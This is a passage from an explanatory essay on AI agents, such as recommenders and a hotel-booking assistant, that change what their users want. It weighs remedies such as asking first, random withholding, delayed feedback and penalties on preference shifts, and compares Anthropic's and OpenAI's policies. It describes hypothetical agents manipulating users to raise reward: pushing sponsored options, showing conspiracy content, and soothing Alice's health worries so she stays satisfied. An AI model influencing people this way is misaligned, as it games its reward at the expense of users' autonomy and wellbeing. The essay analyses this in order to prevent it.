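Another option is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. This helps prevent influence that is slow or that lowers reward at first. Showing Bob conspiracy theories, for example, gives the same total reward as not showing them over two steps, and more from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first. If influencing the person raises the average real-time reward in the long run, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always do it. For example, if changing a user's taste lowers satisfaction by 20 points now and raises it by 1 point in every later conversation, the change increases total satisfaction after more than 20 later conversations.

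Planning only one step ahead also causes problems, because the system counts the clicks that clickbait earns but not the later drop in users' opinion of the site. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. The right planning horizon therefore depends on whether the harm from influence comes early or late, which a developer may not know in advance.

The mathematics alone also can't settle which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that another story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose a child hates piano practice, a teacher insists, and the child comes to love it. Bob's numbers would fit this story just as well, yet most people would favor the child's later preference and Bob's earlier one.

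The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers themselves and assumed that the agent already knows what each version of the person wants and how its actions change them. They see this assumption as strengthening their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. Their work includes no trials with people. Their definition of influence also needs a baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline is hard to define for a hotel assistant, because forty hotels have to appear in some order, and a traveller without an assistant would probably use a search page that also ranks them.

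They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change and usually do it acceptably well without a theory of which wishes count. In the meantime, some partial remedies improve the record of preferences, and others reduce the agent's influence on those preferences or its reason to exert that influence.

### Asking before suggesting

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask what the traveller wants and store her answer with its date before making a suggestion. If she changes her mind, it stores the new answer separately, along with what it had told her. In the numerical model, the agent would record 40 from the first round, whatever the weight w. Fell needed participants' initial answers to each question to tell when they had adopted their agent's opinion.

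But asking first only slows the change in the user's taste, even though it keeps the record accurate. Suppose the agent in the last row of the table asks for an unprompted rating at the start of every round. It records her taste exactly, adds the sponsor's 5 points, and makes its suggestion. Her stated rating then ends up 3 points above her taste, and her taste rises by a tenth of that gap. This is 0.3 points a round, a little under half the earlier rate.

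An earlier conversation can also affect a person's next unprompted answer. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI's confidence still affected participants after the AI was no longer involved. The agent can avoid this only by asking its question before it has said anything on the subject.

Answering questions takes effort, and sometimes the user has no answer. A person who has never thought about districts in Lisbon may invent a preference to be cooperative, and the agent would then store a guess as her considered view. The shopping agents that Saracay and colleagues tested also did far worse when simulated users started with incomplete preferences. An agent that asks first should therefore accept "I don't know" and store it. It then has to explain the options, and her choice will partly depend on the explanation.

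### Withholding suggestions at random

An agent can also leave out its suggestion in a random share of conversations and compare the answers given with and without it. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between them larger than chance would explain must come from the suggestion. The experiments on ratings and bookselling relied on the same logic.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users like the traveller and withholds the suggestion from 100 of them. Their tastes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the sponsor's push adds 7.5 points to the average rating of the other 900. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between the groups, so the platform would almost certainly see that something was wrong.

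It would not learn which of the 900 ratings to correct, or by how much. In the joke experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, some people followed the altered predictions closely and others moved the opposite way, so subtracting 7.5 from everyone's ratings would make some accurate records wrong. The method is also slow for a single user. If the traveller books once a month and the assistant withholds its suggestion one time in ten, she gives about one unprompted answer a year.

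Withholding advice also makes the service worse for the people who don't get it, some of whom came for advice. An agent that must book something cannot withhold its choice. It could shuffle hotels that match the request equally well, with little harm to the user, but this would measure only the effect of order. In the book experiment, the descriptions mattered far more than order. To measure their effect, the agent would have to vary what it writes about each hotel.

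If everyone has used the agent for months, the comparison measures the effect of today's suggestion but misses any change in taste that has already happened in both groups. To detect that change, the platform would need people who have never used the agent, or who used a version that makes no recommendations.

### Feedback in hindsight

Asking users to judge later gives them time to see the results. A traveller who has slept in the central hotel knows whether it was noisy. If the weight she gives to the agent's suggestion has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2 by then, her rating is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48, and the error falls from 24 points to 8.

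Hindsight probably helps most when bad advice has obvious results. It helps less with false beliefs, because the Claude users who adopted them were still satisfied, and with anchoring, because it affected ratings even after people had watched the show. Neither the Claude study nor the anchoring experiments compared an agent trained on delayed feedback with one trained on immediate feedback, so they cannot show how much delayed feedback would improve an agent.

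Training on hindsight ratings can make matters worse, because they are close to the final reward in the table. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is sincerely satisfied. A long delay before the rating gives the assistant more time to bring this about.

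Delayed feedback also has practical problems. Many users will not answer a question about a trip they took three months ago, and those who do may differ from the rest. By then, the developer may not know whether a rating reflects the agent, the hotel or the weather.

### Penalties for changing what people want

Instead of improving the record, a developer can subtract points when the agent changes a user's preferences:

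adjusted score = user's score − λ × estimated shift in preferences

Here λ sets how heavily to count a shift, which is the difference between what the user wants now and what she would have wanted without the agent. Carroll and three colleagues proposed estimating and penalising such shifts in recommender systems in 2022. This requires an estimate of how a person would have changed on her own, which nobody can observe for someone who is using the system.

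A penalty of this kind also treats all shifts alike. Suppose the assistant can choose between three replies, with these invented values.

| Reply | User's score | Shift in preferences | Adjusted score, λ = 0.2 | Adjusted score, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain list of hotels | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| An honest explanation of noise, trams and prices | 8 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| A sales pitch for the centre | 9 | 6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

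As the penalty weight λ increases, the highest-scoring option switches from the sales pitch to the plain list. The honest explanation never scores highest, because it changes her preferences more than the pitch does and pleases her slightly less. This could easily happen in practice, since a fact she had never considered may change her mind more than praise does. To favour the explanation, the developer would have to exempt changes caused by accurate and balanced information from the penalty, which would require a way to recognise such information.

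### Ignoring gains made through influence

A related remedy doesn't penalise the agent for influencing the user, but gives it no credit for doing so. The developer scores every outcome by the preferences the user had at the start, or by those she would have had without the agent. If the assistant persuades the traveller to like the centre, it gains nothing, because the centre is still scored at 40, based on her original preferences.

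This removes the direct incentive to make people easier to please, but not influence that happens for other reasons. In the numerical model, the traveller's taste rises because a sponsor adds 5 points to each suggestion, and it would rise just as fast if neither the sponsor nor the agent stood to gain from the change. Poor training data could have the same effect.

The drawback is the lock-in that Charlie's chatbot illustrates. Suppose the traveller's taste for city centres rises to 70 over several years, for reasons of her own. An agent that still scored hotels by a taste of 40 would be off by 30 points and would discount her honest requests. Using the preferences she would have had without the agent allows for such changes, but only if the developer can estimate those preferences. It also doesn't count the improvement people seek from a teacher or therapist as a benefit.

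A developer could combine these remedies according to the stakes. An unprompted question and an occasional shuffled list are simple enough to use when an agent helps someone choose a hotel. Objectives that discount influence make more sense when a developer trains an agent over long conversations about health, money or politics, and when somebody else could gain a lot from a change in the user's preferences.

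### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers already give their models written rules on influence. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar purpose for OpenAI's models, and its "root"-level rules override anything a business or user asks for. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates since the October 2025 edition, in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and what the model can do. The summaries do not mention stored preferences. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents intend.

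OpenAI and Anthropic both oppose manipulation in these documents. OpenAI includes it among its red lines, promising not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Anthropic treats it as a matter of character, and groups it with flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as things people often see as corrosive. Neither company gives a test in these passages for telling manipulation from a persuasive explanation.

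OpenAI is more specific about money, and says its models may not pursue revenue or extra sales for OpenAI or other language model providers as a goal of their own. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the approved answer says that the free plan may serve them well. The rule gives more freedom to businesses that build on the model. In another example, a shop called Acme tells its assistant to steer customers towards Acme's products without disparaging competitors, and OpenAI approves of an answer that does so. A hotel chain's assistant could presumably recommend the chain's hotels in the same way. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, but to give the business less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows.

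Anthropic also has a usage policy for its customers. From 12 November 2026, it will bar them from using Claude to conceal the source of messages or build infrastructure for political or commercial influence operations, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. The new version drops a blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting but still prohibits deceptive targeting.

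The two documents largely agree on autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, and to voice concerns without overriding those decisions. OpenAI lets its models push back politely but has them respect the user's final decision. Some outsiders want models to speak up more. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, which offers draft text for such documents, proposes that an AI should sometimes raise an ethical consideration the person has missed, without pressing it. Doing so also influences the person, and ParetoUD would forbid it if any version of the person would rather not have heard the consideration.

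Anthropic goes further on reliance. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. The same help may be wrong for someone who has said they want to improve their own skills. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages language likely to contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That section addresses companionship more than the habit of letting an assistant choose.

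Whether endorsement on reflection solves the problem of changing preferences depends on who does the reflecting. Bob would endorse the influence that made him a conspiracy theorist, and Alice would endorse the assistant's influence once it had soothed her worries. If Anthropic means the judgement of a well-informed person whom Claude has not swayed, it has chosen something like the privileged reward, and Claude has to estimate what that person would think.

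None of these passages states what an agent may record as a preference, but OpenAI's rule for agents on long tasks comes closest. The agent and user must agree on the scope of the task, including which actions and costs are acceptable, and the system should keep an auditable, structured record of the agreement. OpenAI also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically, which is a good reason not to treat every yes as evidence of a preference. Elsewhere, OpenAI lets a user's history override some of the model's default behaviour, but that passage does not address whether the assistant had shaped that history.

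In OpenAI's example of an agreed scope, a user planning a business trip to London asks for flights, ground transport and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant lists its plan, including a $4,000 budget and the assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. This protects the user from an unwanted booking, but it also suggests a preference before asking about it, as in the numerical model. If the user replies "yes, go ahead", the assistant has permission to book non-stop flights for this trip. Recording "prefers non-stop flights" in memory would go beyond that permission, because the user never raised the subject.
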